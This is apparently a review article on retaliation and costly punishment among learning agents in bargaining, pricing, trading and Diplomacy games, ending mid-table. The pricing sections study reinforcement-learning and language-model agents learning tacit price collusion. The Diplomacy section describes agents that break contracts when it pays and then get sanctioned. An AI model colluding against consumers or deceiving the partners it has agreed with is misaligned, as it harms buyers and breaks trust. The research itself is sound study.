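# Retaliation and Punishment Among Learning Agents in Bargaining

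## Bargaining games, costly punishment and the agents that learn in them

In bargaining, parties who would all gain from a deal settle how to divide the gain. Economists and computer scientists study it with small games whose rules fix who may propose, who may refuse and what everyone earns. Some of the players are learning agents, programs whose behaviour changes with the rewards they collect, what they come to believe about an opponent, or the text on which developers train them. When learning agents meet the same partner repeatedly, one may give up some of its own payoff to hurt another that made a poor offer, broke an agreement or caused a loss.

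### The ultimatum game, once and repeated

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues described in 1982, a proposer makes one offer to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares; if she rejects, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives the payoffs for a sum of 1, where p is the offer and q is the smallest offer the responder will accept. If p is at least q, the proposer earns 1 − p and the responder earns p. Otherwise, both earn zero.

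Game theorists solve the game from the end backwards. A responder who cares only about her own payoff accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest positive amount. These strategies form the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best available at every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. The game has many other Nash equilibria, which require only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) gives an example in which the responder rejects anything below half and the proposer therefore offers half. That equilibrium depends on the responder's threat to reject low offers. It is not subgame perfect, because a responder who actually faced a low offer would do better to accept it.

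In the repeated game, the same two players meet for further rounds, either in fixed roles or taking turns as proposer. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, use a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that another round follows. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ). Offers are either high (half) or low (close to nothing), and each player reacts to the other's latest move. Without repetition, only the low split is stable, but with repetition, fair play can hold out against unfair newcomers. In long games, it does so when responders always demand half and proposers offer whatever the responder last demanded. The model is evolutionary, meaning that successful strategies spread through a population but individuals do not learn, so it does not establish whether learning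 agents would come to play fairly.

### What counts as costly punishment

Costly punishment is an action that lowers another agent's payoff at an immediate loss to the punisher. Rejecting a positive offer fits this definition. Suppose a proposer holds 10 units and offers the responder 2. If the responder rejects the offer, she loses 2 units and the proposer loses 8, so she gives up one unit for every four he loses.

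Retaliation is punishment aimed at an agent because of something it did to the punisher, or something the punisher believes it did. Fabiansson and Denson (2012), in *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, separated this motive from reactions to the offers themselves by keeping the offers constant. Students gave a short speech over a video link, and a fictitious partner then told some of them that listening had been a waste of time. Later everyone received the same mix of offers from that partner and from strangers. The insulted students rejected more of the partner's offers than the control group did, a difference that the split alone cannot explain. Students also chose between $6 each for themselves and the partner, and $5 for themselves and nothing for the partner, so punishing the partner cost $1. However, the second option also gave $5 to a bystander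 who would otherwise have received nothing, so a student could have chosen it out of kindness to the bystander.

Withdrawing cooperation looks like costly punishment from outside, but it requires no immediate sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. With a typical set of payoffs, a player facing a defector earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player who stops cooperating after a betrayal therefore hurts the betrayer and gains 1 at the same time. The threat of withdrawal may still discipline a partner very well.

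The other is self-defence that leaves the agent better off. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) built a game of consensus decisions in which two learning agents take turns to make a modest or a demanding proposal, and the other can support it, stand aside or veto it. At their main settings, vetoing a demanding proposal gives an agent an immediate payoff 0.15 higher than standing aside does. The veto blocks the proposer, and in a log of the game it would look much like a rejected ultimatum offer. But an agent that cared about neither the proposer's losses nor the future would still cast it. Evidence of costly punishment therefore has to include the payoff that the punishing agent gave up.

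### When a rejection pays for itself

A payoff maximiser accepts the earlier offer of 2 out of 10 if the game lasts a single round. Suppose instead that the game continues with the same proposer, and that one rejection raises every later offer from 2 to 4, while acceptance leaves the offers at 2. A payoff one round ahead is multiplied by δ, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on.

Accepting every time is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

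Rejecting once and accepting from then on is worth 0 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4δ/(1 − δ).

The second sum is larger when 4δ > 2, or δ > 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the players can expect one more round after the present one, so the 2 units she gives up now equal the 2 extra units she can expect to gain later. At δ = 0.9, rejecting is worth 36 and accepting is worth 20, so she should reject. At δ = 0.3, rejecting is worth about 1.7 and accepting about 2.9, so she should accept.

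The threshold depends on how quickly and how far the proposer raises its offers. If rejection raises the offers only to 3, δ must exceed two thirds. If the proposer raises the offer only after k rejections in a row, the condition becomes δᵏ > 0.5, so δ must exceed 0.71 for two rejections and 0.93 for ten. This matters when the proposer is itself a learning program, because it may need many rejections before it raises its offers. If the final round is known, nobody gains by rejecting in it. Two payoff maximisers who both understand this therefore gain nothing by rejecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

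A threat to punish is credible if the punisher would still have reason to carry it out when the time comes. The responder's threat to reject an offer of 2 is not credible in a single round. It is credible in the repeated game with δ above 0.5, but only if accepting would lower her later payoffs. Suppose the proposer usually offers 4, tries 2 once, and will return to 4 next round whatever she does. Accepting then gives her 2 now and leaves her later payoffs unchanged, so she has no reason to reject, however patient she is.

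Van Elteren and Kleshnina also use "credible" to mean subgame perfect, and in their game a long future can make a threat lose its credibility. They examined a rule under which an agent lets demanding proposals pass in normal times and vetoes them during a dispute. Letting one pass during a dispute restores normal relations with probability 0.65. The rule is credible only when the chance of a further round lies between 2/9 and about 0.34. Above that range, the agent does better to give in, because the prospect of restored relations outweighs what it gains by its veto. A longer future favours punishment in the ultimatum example because rejection leads to better offers, whereas in the consensus game it is giving in that leads back to the better state.

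### Two motives, and how people behave

A responder who rejects an offer of 2 in order to receive 4 next time is making an investment, and need not feel any ill will. Another responder may reject out of anger at the offer, and would do so even if the two players were never to meet again. Both may reject exactly the same offers in a repeated game, so experimenters separate the motives by having players meet only once, when rejecting an offer cannot bring a better one later.

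In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) had people play 48 anonymous games with changing partners. Proposers saw only their total points, and only at the end, so no rejection could improve a later offer. Responders still rejected 33.3% of offers that gave them 20% of the sum. In a second version, the impunity game, a responder who rejected lost her own share but the proposer kept his, and rejections fell to 6.5%. Responders reported more anger in that version, though still not much (1.56 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4). People therefore reject offers even when this cannot bring better ones, but rarely when it leaves the proposer unharmed. This counts against the idea that they reject simply to vent. The results fit better with anger that makes people want to hurt the proposer, although frowning, the bodily sign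 of anger that the team measured, did not predict rejection.

Anger is only one of the backward-looking explanations. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, also list spite, reciprocity, inequity aversion, fairness and frustration. To quantify inequity aversion, suppose a responder loses α units of satisfaction for every unit by which she ends up behind the proposer. Accepting 2 out of 10 leaves her 6 behind, so it is worth 2 − 6α to her. Rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects whenever α exceeds one third. In their own model, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe equate this dislike of being behind with spite, and it is both necessary and sufficient for rejecting positive offers. Moral concern in the model only raises the demands of people who already dislike being behind.

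Schank and Miller summarise several meta-analyses in which the average offer is 41.5% of the sum, the average smallest acceptable offer is 27.1%, and responders reject 16% of offers. Half is the most common offer. The rejection rate falls roughly linearly as offers rise, from nearly 100% for offers of nothing to almost zero for offers of half. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, likewise found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16% across 37 papers, with fewer rejections when the sum was larger.

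People usually reject fewer offers when they believe a computer made them. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, 2003), 19 people in a brain scanner rejected offers of $1 and $2 out of $10 significantly more often when the offers seemed to come from a person than when a computer made identical ones. In *Money talks*, a later, similar study, participants rejected 34% of human proposals and 18% of computer proposals, counting fair and unfair ones together. One exception is *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, which added a passive third player who received a share but had no say. Responders in that study accepted 52% of human offers and 53% of computer offers.

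People may reject fewer offers from computers because a computer has no intentions to punish, but also because it usually has no money to lose. In *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game*, for instance, the answer to a computer-generated offer affected only the responder's own payoff, which makes that condition an impunity game. Buskens and colleagues saw rejections collapse in the impunity game even though all the proposers were human. Some of the drop for computers may well occur because the proposer has nothing to lose, but we can't tell how much from the human-computer comparison alone.

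### Four kinds of learner

Value learners, the simplest programs in this research, estimate the total discounted payoff that will follow each action in each situation. After every round, the program moves its estimate for the action it took slightly towards the payoff it just received plus δ times its estimate for what comes next. The two standard methods differ in which estimate they use for that last term. Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available in the next situation, while SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the estimate for the action the program actually takes there. For people, the discount factor δ describes patience or the chance of meeting again, but here the programmer sets it.

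A value learner has to discover the benefit of rejecting by trying it, earning zero, and then receiving better offers, because it does not derive the threshold of 0.5. With δ = 0.9, a Q-learner that has worked out the example above stores 36 for rejecting the offer of 2 and 34.4 for accepting it, since the value of accepting includes the option to reject in the next round. The gap of 1.6 is less than a twentieth of either figure, so noise in the estimates can easily hide it. Programs do find such gains, though. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Q-learning responders who lose at first by holding out but earn more in the long run because proposers have to raise their offers. Designers can also choose what a program values. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* gives each player one table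 for payoff and another for fairness.

Researchers use deep reinforcement learning when a game has too many situations to list in a table, such as when offers can take any value and the whole history matters. The agent's policy is a neural network that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely.

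A Bayesian planner keeps an explicit model of its opponent. After every move it updates the probability of each opponent type, then chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a responder of this kind assigns probability p to a proposer who will raise the offer from 2 to 4 after one rejection, and 1 − p to one who will never raise it. If she accepts whatever comes after her rejection, rejecting has the higher expected payoff when δ > 1/(1 + p). The threshold is again 0.5 if she is certain the proposer will yield, but it rises to two thirds when p = 0.5 and to 0.8 when p = 0.25. Doubt about whether the proposer will yield therefore makes punishment less worthwhile, even for a planner that computes everything correctly.

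Language-model agents choose their moves with a large language model, which learns to continue text and so picks up whatever the text records about how people bargain. Developers may then train the model further on the rewards of a game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) prompts models to play the responder in the ultimatum game, offers them every unfair split of sums of various sizes, and treats rejection as costly punishment. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model as the proposer in a version with several rounds of counter-offers, where both sides get nothing unless they agree by the last round. The responder in that training is a fixed program, so only the proposer learns. Rejections by a prompted model are harder to interpret than rejections by a value learner that started from an empty table. The ultimatum game is among the most widely studied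 games in the social sciences, and *Sparks of Rationality* raises the possibility that models react to emotion in human-like ways because their training data already describe how people play it.

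## Whether agents learn to punish from reward alone

A program that learns only from reward will learn to punish a partner if punishing has increased its reward. Researchers have looked for this behavior in consensus bargaining, pricing and trading games. Some trained agents respond to a partner's deviation in a way that makes it unprofitable. Many others reach agreement or keep prices high without any credible threat of punishment.

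### How credit reaches a rejection

The responder in the earlier example receives offers of 2 out of 10 and can raise every later offer to 4 by rejecting once. A Q-learner in her place, with δ = 0.9, starts with a table of zeros. Its learning rate is 0.1, so each update closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and the latest evidence. After accepting a low offer 100 times, the program values acceptance at 12.7. If it then rejects one by chance, it earns nothing in that round, and its estimate for what comes next is also zero because it has never seen an offer of 4. The value of rejecting therefore stays at zero, even though the rejection has raised every later offer to 4.

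The gain is recorded elsewhere in the table. Over the next 100 rounds the program accepts offers of 4, and the value it assigns to receiving such an offer rises to 25.4. The update credits rejection with this gain only when the program faces another low offer, perhaps in a new game, and rejects it. The value of rejecting then moves a tenth of the way from zero towards 0.9 × 25.4, or 22.8. If the other entries don't change, eight such rejections raise it to 13.0, just above the value of accepting, and from then on the program prefers to reject low offers.

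The program has to make those eight rejections while its table still rates rejecting lower than accepting, so they come from exploration, the occasional random moves a learner makes to try other actions. A program that randomly rejects one low offer in fifty needs about 400 low offers to make eight rejections.

Learning to punish is much harder when the proposer is also learning. Suppose the proposer considers only the current round, has the same learning rate, and values each offer at the amount it keeps, which is 8 units for an offer of 2 and 6 units for an offer of 4. Each rejection lowers the value of the low offer by a tenth, so the proposer switches only after three rejections in a row. If the responder rejects one offer in fifty, the chance that it rejects three given consecutive offers is 1 in 125,000. Scattered rejections leave the low offer worth about 7.8 on average, so the proposer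 keeps making it, and the responder learns that rejecting brings only a loss.

Some Q-learners do get past this stage. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Q-learners in the ultimatum game generally reach fairer splits when they give more weight to past experience and to future rewards. This makes sense because a responder with a low δ gains nothing from rejecting, and one that quickly overwrites old experience can lose a useful lesson after a few bad rounds. However, a fair split does not show whether the responder would still reject an unfair one. Once proposers reliably offer 4, the responder no longer sees offers of 2, so its estimated value for rejecting them stays where it was after the last rejection, and ordinary play will not correct it if it is wrong.

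### A threat that trained pairs rarely use

This problem appears in van Elteren and Kleshnina's consensus game, which is close to bargaining. Two agents alternate as proposer, and the payoffs in each round are as follows.

| Proposal | Proposer, if it passes | Responder supports | Responder stands aside | Responder vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Demanding | 1.25 | −0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

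A veto also lowers the proposer's payoff by 0.05. Vetoing a demanding proposal immediately gives the responder 0.15 more than standing aside, so any loss from the veto comes later. Vetoing a demanding proposal during ordinary play leads to a revision round, in which the next proposer can make only a modest proposal. Any other veto starts a dispute.

Under the rule described in the previous section, agents let demanding proposals pass in ordinary play, but in a dispute they veto them and make modest proposals themselves. An agent weighs 0.15 now against a better position next round, and this tradeoff sets both limits of the range in which the rule is credible. Let β be the weight on the next round, equal to the discount factor of 0.9 times the chance that the round takes place.

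In ordinary play, an agent that lets a demanding proposal pass gives up the 0.15 it would gain from a veto. In return, it can make a demanding proposal itself next round, which is worth 0.75 more than the modest one that a revision round would allow. Letting the proposal pass is therefore worthwhile if 0.75β is at least 0.15, which requires β of at least 0.2 and a chance of another round of at least 2/9. In a dispute, a veto again gains 0.15, but letting the proposal pass would restore ordinary play with probability 0.65, and ordinary play is again worth about 0.75 more to the next proposer. The veto is worthwhile only if 0.65 × 0.75 × β is at most 0.15, which limits the chance of another round to about 0.34. When both conditions hold, partners meet for only 1.3 to 1.5 rounds on average.

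Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained 1,000 pairs of SARSA learners at each of 23 continuation probabilities, for 2,000,000 rounds per pair. Each learner's table started at zero. The researchers then took each agent's most likely action in every situation as its rule and checked whether either agent could gain by changing its rules. The path check covered the situations that a pair reaches from ordinary play. The full incentive audit covered every situation, including disputes and those after proposals that neither agent would make. A pair that passes the full audit has a subgame-perfect set of rules, so all its threats are credible.

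With a 23/24 chance of another round, the pairs agreed in 95.1% of their final rounds. The path check was passed by 88.9% of pairs, and only 5.7% of agents could have gained by changing an action along the path they normally followed. Only three of the 1,000 pairs passed the full audit, and about 94% of agents could have gained by changing an action somewhere. Disputes made up 0.1% of the final rounds, so the agents had little recent experience of the situations in which their threats mattered.

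At a continuation probability of 5/6, disputes took up 3.4% of rounds and 35.3% of pairs passed the full audit. All the pairs that passed kept their proposals modest, so their success may not reflect better learning of punishment. In the simplest rule of this kind, agents always propose modestly and would veto a demanding proposal because the veto gives them 0.15 more immediately. No pair at this setting learned a pattern of ordinary play in which both agents let demanding proposals pass.

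Changing the starting values gives the strongest evidence that lack of experience is the cause. When every entry in the table starts high, untried actions look attractive and the agents try them. With a 23/24 chance of another round and tables that started at zero, agents tried 70.9% of the available actions fewer than twenty times during training. With high starting values, that share fell to practically nothing, and 38% to 39% of pairs passed the full audit. They also agreed less often, in 76.6% of rounds. Longer training also helped, but slowly. When van Elteren and Kleshnina extended training to 200 million rounds for 100 of the zero-start pairs, 26% passed.

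Even where the threat was credible, the learners did not find the punishment rule, or keep it when they started with it. None of 600 pairs found it in 8,000 rounds, and none of 300 pairs had it after 100,000. The researchers then started 600 pairs with the correct values for the rule in their tables. All 600 abandoned it within 300 rounds, and in 587 of them the first change was that a responder began to veto demanding proposals in ordinary play.

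This is partly because restraint has such a small advantage. With a 0.30 chance of another round, letting a demanding proposal pass beats vetoing it by 0.0525, and three relationships in a row that end right after an act of restraint can erase that margin from an agent's estimates. Random choice also makes restraint less worthwhile, because at this setting the partner must show restraint at least 85% of the time, and a partner exploring at the normal rate shows it only about half the time.

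#### What disputes do to the veto

To see how the learners would behave after a breakdown, van Elteren and Kleshnina restarted copies of the trained pairs in a dispute and let them keep learning. They restarted control copies in ordinary play. At the 23/24 setting with tables that had started at zero, 28.1% of agents changed some part of their dispute behaviour within 2,000 rounds of a single dispute, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the controls. The most common change was to stop vetoing demanding proposals during disputes.

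Repeated disputes weakened the threat further. After 100 disputes, 18.6% of agents would veto, during a dispute, the same kind of proposal that they would make there themselves, compared with 38.8% in the controls. The share of rounds in which a proposal passed with someone standing aside was 83.6% in both groups, so tracking only agreements would not have revealed the loss of the threat.

Much of this change looks like drift in values that the agents had barely tested, rather than agents discovering that giving in restores good relations. The incentive at this setting does favor giving in for the symmetric rule, but dropping the veto of demanding proposals would have benefited only 43.5% of the agents that held it. Agents dropped it in 22% of the cases where doing so helped and in 17% of the cases where it did not. The erosion also largely disappears when the tables start with high values,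 so it is evidence about poorly explored disputes more than about bargaining in general.

A threat can remain credible over longer futures if the partners take different roles in a dispute. One agent keeps making demanding proposals and vetoes the other's, while the other makes modest proposals and gives way. The first agent then loses nothing from the dispute, so it has no reason to stop. This arrangement is credible when the continuation probability is above about 0.338. At the 23/24 setting, 75 pairs had learned the main parts of the arrangement, but none of them passed the full audit.

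In bargaining, unlike in many other games, an offender can escape punishment by improving its offer. Van Elteren and Kleshnina show this in a version without learning, where a veto reduces the responder's payoff by 0.5 and proposers may demand anything from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.8, a threat to pass only empty proposals forever would sustain demands of up to 0.9. But once that punishment begins, a proposer can demand just under 0.5, and the responder will let it pass because a veto would reduce its payoff by more. The proposer gains by doing this, so the original threat is not credible. The threat becomes credible if proposers may make only the original demand or an empty proposal.

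### The deviation test in pricing games

If ordinary play does not reveal a threat, a researcher can try to provoke one with a deviation test, which forces one trained agent off its usual behaviour and records what the other does. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) compares the results in trading costs, but the comparison works equally well with profits. Let B be the deviator's profit without the deviation, N its profit if it deviates and the other agent carries on as before, and R its profit if it deviates and the other agent responds. Deviating gains N − B if the other agent does not react, and the reaction takes away N − R. The reaction deters the deviation if it takes away at least as much as deviating gains, which is the case when R is no higher than B.

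Most deviation tests come from pricing games, in which two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Each firm would gain in the current round by undercutting a high price, but both earn more over time if neither does, so the results are evidence about learned punishment. The firms bargain only tacitly, through the prices that divide the market between them. Because they exchange no offers, the results do not show how the same agents would treat an unfair offer.

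Emilio Calvano and colleagues made the test well known with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They trained pairs of Q-learners that chose among 15 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous round. The agents settled on prices well above the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut for one round, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, which made the result important for competition policy because a price that firms defend by retaliation resembles a cartel price.

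### Punishment or a return to the usual price

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and then switched learning off. On average, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. After a forced undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303 from a starting price of about 1.78. The agent that undercut gained 0.035 in discounted profit in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the original finding holds on this point.

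They next forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The higher price sent customers to the rival, so the rival had no loss to retaliate for. The rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned to normal just as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported that rivals respond similarly to price increases and undercuts in the same pricing game.

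Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule may in principle respond to every departure from an agreed price, including a generous one, but they offer a simpler explanation for what these agents do. Two frozen agents that react only to the last pair of prices can be in just 225 situations, and each situation always leads to the same next one. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led to the same price or the same repeating cycle, so those pairs would have returned to normal after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70.4% of the time, though trained pairs did so 99.2% of the time and almost three times as fast. The return to high prices, which had looked like forgiveness after a punishment, is therefore weak evidence of either.

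Other tests support the same conclusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until the agent undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Of 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut this opponent within four rounds. When the researchers matched agents from different training runs, prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A punishing rule that the researchers wrote by hand into the same kind of table worked as intended, so the agents had enough memory for such a rule, but training had fitted each of them to one particular partner.

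The strongest evidence against the original interpretation is that agents could have gained by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each agent's most profitable plan against its partner's frozen table, allowing the agent to anticipate every reaction. This plan earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's usual behaviour, and 10.4% more in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule. A one-round undercut fails because the agent then goes back to its old pricing, whereas a deviator that planned ahead would do better.

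This standard is demanding, because no Q-learner knows its partner's whole table, and a partner that kept learning would change its behavior while the plan was under way. Still, the result shows that the frozen partner's reactions are not enough to make high prices the best choice. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think high prices persist because agents stop trying alternatives as exploration fades. Like the consensus learners that rarely reached disputes, their agents behaved sensibly in the situations they usually met and poorly in others.

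### Whether the two pricing audits conflict

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that Q-learners do punish in the pricing game. They copied a running market, including all its future random draws, and forced one agent in the copy to deviate for one round. Any later difference between the two markets must then come from the deviation, apart from small inconsistencies in how computers run language models.

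A firm that cares only about its current profit also follows a rival's price cut part of the way, so a lower price after a deviation is not enough to show punishment. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm would cut by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit the deviator cuts. The Q-learners cut by 1.3, and the deviation lost money. An agent that cuts further than its best reply for the current round gives up current profit, which is closer to costly punishment than the veto in the consensus game is.

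Both studies find that the rival answers a one-round undercut with a lower price and that the undercut is usually unprofitable, but they draw different conclusions. Tran and Yu say that an agent enforces a high price if its response makes the tested cut unprofitable, whatever rule produced the response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require a rule that also protects the high price against more profitable deviations, and they find no such rule. An agent can meet Tran and Yu's looser standard with a table that reacts in the same way to almost any surprise.

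The price rise is the most informative test of retaliation because it separates a response to harm from a response to change. On that evidence, Q-learners in pricing games have learned to respond to simple undercuts in a way that has the effect of punishment, but there is little sign that they do so because a rival has harmed them. The one-round undercut alone could have shown the punishing effect but not whether harm was the reason for it, and high prices alone could have shown neither.

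Another way to test whether the responses matter is to train agents not to make them. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalised agents for changing their behaviour in response to past moves and added artificial experiences in which deviations went unpunished. According to Koulouris and Campajola's summary, prices became less collusive and retaliation weakened. This suggests that the responses help keep prices high. But the penalty discourages every reaction to history, and the artificial experiences also teach agents that deviating is profitable, so the experiment does not isolate punishment as the cause.

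### Language models that learn only what they try

Tran and Yu also trained small language models in the pricing game, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. They ran eight sessions with the same random draws and made prices more likely if they led to higher profits than the average across those sessions. The credit for each price included discounted profits from later rounds, so training could in principle reinforce a punishment that lowered profits at first but raised them later.

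When the model trained against copies of itself, it settled on a fixed markup of about half a unit over cost, near the competitive level. It did not respond to its rival's pricing, and kept its own price unchanged after the other firm cut its price by 10%. Its copies never cheated systematically, so nothing in training taught it to make its price depend on theirs. This result applies only to training against copies, because the same model learned quite different behaviour against other opponents.

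The model learned to keep prices at the monopoly level against a rival that copied its last price, because cheating had lost it money. But it did not learn to punish cheating by others. When Tran and Yu paired it with a copy of itself, neither firm responded to a 10% price cut, and the firm that made the cut gained 0.39 of a round's competitive profit. They found the same in all three training runs.

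A third opponent cheated by undercutting the monopoly price in about half the rounds. Only a price war could temporarily stop the cheating, and to start one the model had to price well below both the opponent's reduced price and the competitive price. The model never learned to do this, but it did learn to match each cut. Two copies of this model charged almost the same high prices and earned almost the same profits as the pair trained against the copying rival. But in the first training run, a copy that cut its price by 10% now lost money because the other copy matched the cut in full. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced their high prices in this way, two of them narrowly, and small cuts were still profitable.

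The price war is the clearest case of costly punishment in this study, and it would have been profitable. Starting one early in a session would have earned the model more than matching the rival's cuts, by about one round's competitive profit. But in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in each training run. Matching was easy to discover because the model only had to copy the rival's last price from its prompt, while a price war required a number that wasn't there.

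Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in one of 50 runs when they had as much experience as the language model, and in 49 of 50 when they had 30 times as much. To check whether the language model could learn the price war, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of its responses to cheating with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen that response. In all four main runs, the model then learned to start price wars, and did so in 30% to 58% of the responses it chose itself. In three of those runs, however, it started them only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them. At the higher prices where its copies settled, it just matched the cut. The models were small and each condition had only a few runs. Larger models might explore more widely, although untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often.

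### Trading and social dilemmas

The best evidence of learned punishment outside pricing comes from Koulouris and Campajola, who trained ten pairs of deep reinforcement learning agents to sell the same asset. Each agent had ten periods to sell 100 units, and every sale lowered the price for both. The agents learned to start by selling more slowly than two competing sellers would in equilibrium, which reduced their costs. The researchers then forced one agent to make the first trade of a schedule that would have been profitable against an opponent that did not react.

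The other agent could see only the price, but it sold faster over the next few periods and pushed the price down while the deviator still had units to sell. In all 10,000 paired comparisons, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. The punisher earned almost as much as it would have by ignoring the deviation, but it could have earned more with similar selling schedules that did less harm to the deviator. The test covered one deviation in a market with almost no random price movement, so it does not rule out that the agents would react the same way to a harmless surprise.

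Agents do not learn to punish in every market of this kind. Tran and Yu found that Q-learners in a different trading game also came to trade like a cartel, but an agent did not respond when its rival traded more aggressively, and the deviation was profitable. The agents had stopped trying some aggressive orders because random noise during training made those orders look worse than they were.

Social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates, show why the opponent's learning matters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, simple learners tend to defect, while those that account for how their opponent learns can learn tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand et al., 2025) identifies conditions under which Q-learners move towards Pavlov, a strategy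 that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. A Pavlov player therefore answers a betrayal with defection and can later return to cooperation. Both players in the model share one table of Q-values, so whatever one learns, the other learns too. This removes much of the difficulty of learning alongside an independent partner.

These results do not settle whether reward alone would teach an agent to give up some of its own reward to fine another, because defecting against a defector brings an immediate gain. In public-goods experiments, where people choose how much to contribute to a common fund, some pay money to punish others. An agent learning from reward would have to recover that loss through the offender's later contributions. In third-party punishment, someone who suffered no harm pays to punish the offender. A learner in that position can recover its loss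 only if it meets the offender later or receives some other reward for punishing. Otherwise, punishing lowers its own reward and benefits only other agents.

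## Punishment rules built into negotiating agents

Designers can build punishment into an agent's decision rule instead of leaving the agent to learn it. The agent then punishes whenever a particular event occurs, whether or not punishing has ever raised its reward. Researchers can use such agents to measure how retaliation affects the other players, but not to explain how it arises. In the board game Diplomacy, a built-in tendency to punish made broken agreements rare. In games where the players had different ideas of a fair outcome, a similar rule led agents to punish fair play.

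### Contracts that agents can break

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for supply centres. Two units of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs someone else's support to advance. The players negotiate before each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule obliges them to keep their promises.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, replaced conversation between players with formal contracts, each restricting what two agents could do in the coming turn. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available was peace, which barred each agent from moving into the other's provinces or supply centres, or helping anyone else to do so. It took effect if both agents proposed it. Under the Propose-Choose protocol,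 a contract fixed all of both agents' moves for the turn. Each agent could offer one contract to each other player, and two agents had a deal only if both then chose the same contract.

The agents evaluated contracts by simulating the next turn many times and estimating each side's chance of winning. Under Propose-Choose, they looked for the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, known as the Nash bargaining solution. For example, a contract that raises the two agents' chances by 3 and 2 percentage points has a product of 6, so it beats one that raises them by 4 and 1, which has a product of 4.

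Agents that always kept their contracts, called Baseline Negotiators, won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With peace contracts alone, they won up to 56% more often.

Kramár and colleagues then added agents that could break contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and then chooses its moves as if it had signed nothing. A Conditional Deviator works out its best move assuming its partner will honour the contract, and breaks the contract if it expects any gain from doing so. Both kinds beat the Baseline Negotiators, with the Conditional Deviators winning two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators.

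### Shunning and sanctioning

The researchers tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with an agent that has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to reduce the deviator's chance of winning. An ordinary agent i picks the move with the highest expected value V<sub>i</sub>, its own estimated chance of winning. After agent j breaks a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent instead picks the move with the highest value of

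V<sub>i</sub> − αV<sub>j</sub>

and continues to do so until the game ends. The number α sets how much weight the agent places on harming the deviator. At α = 0 it behaves like a Baseline Negotiator. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose a Sanctioning Agent has three possible moves, with these invented chances of winning.

| Move | Own chance | Deviator's chance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
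|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Block the deviator | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.05 | −0.27 |
| Attack with everything | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.24 |

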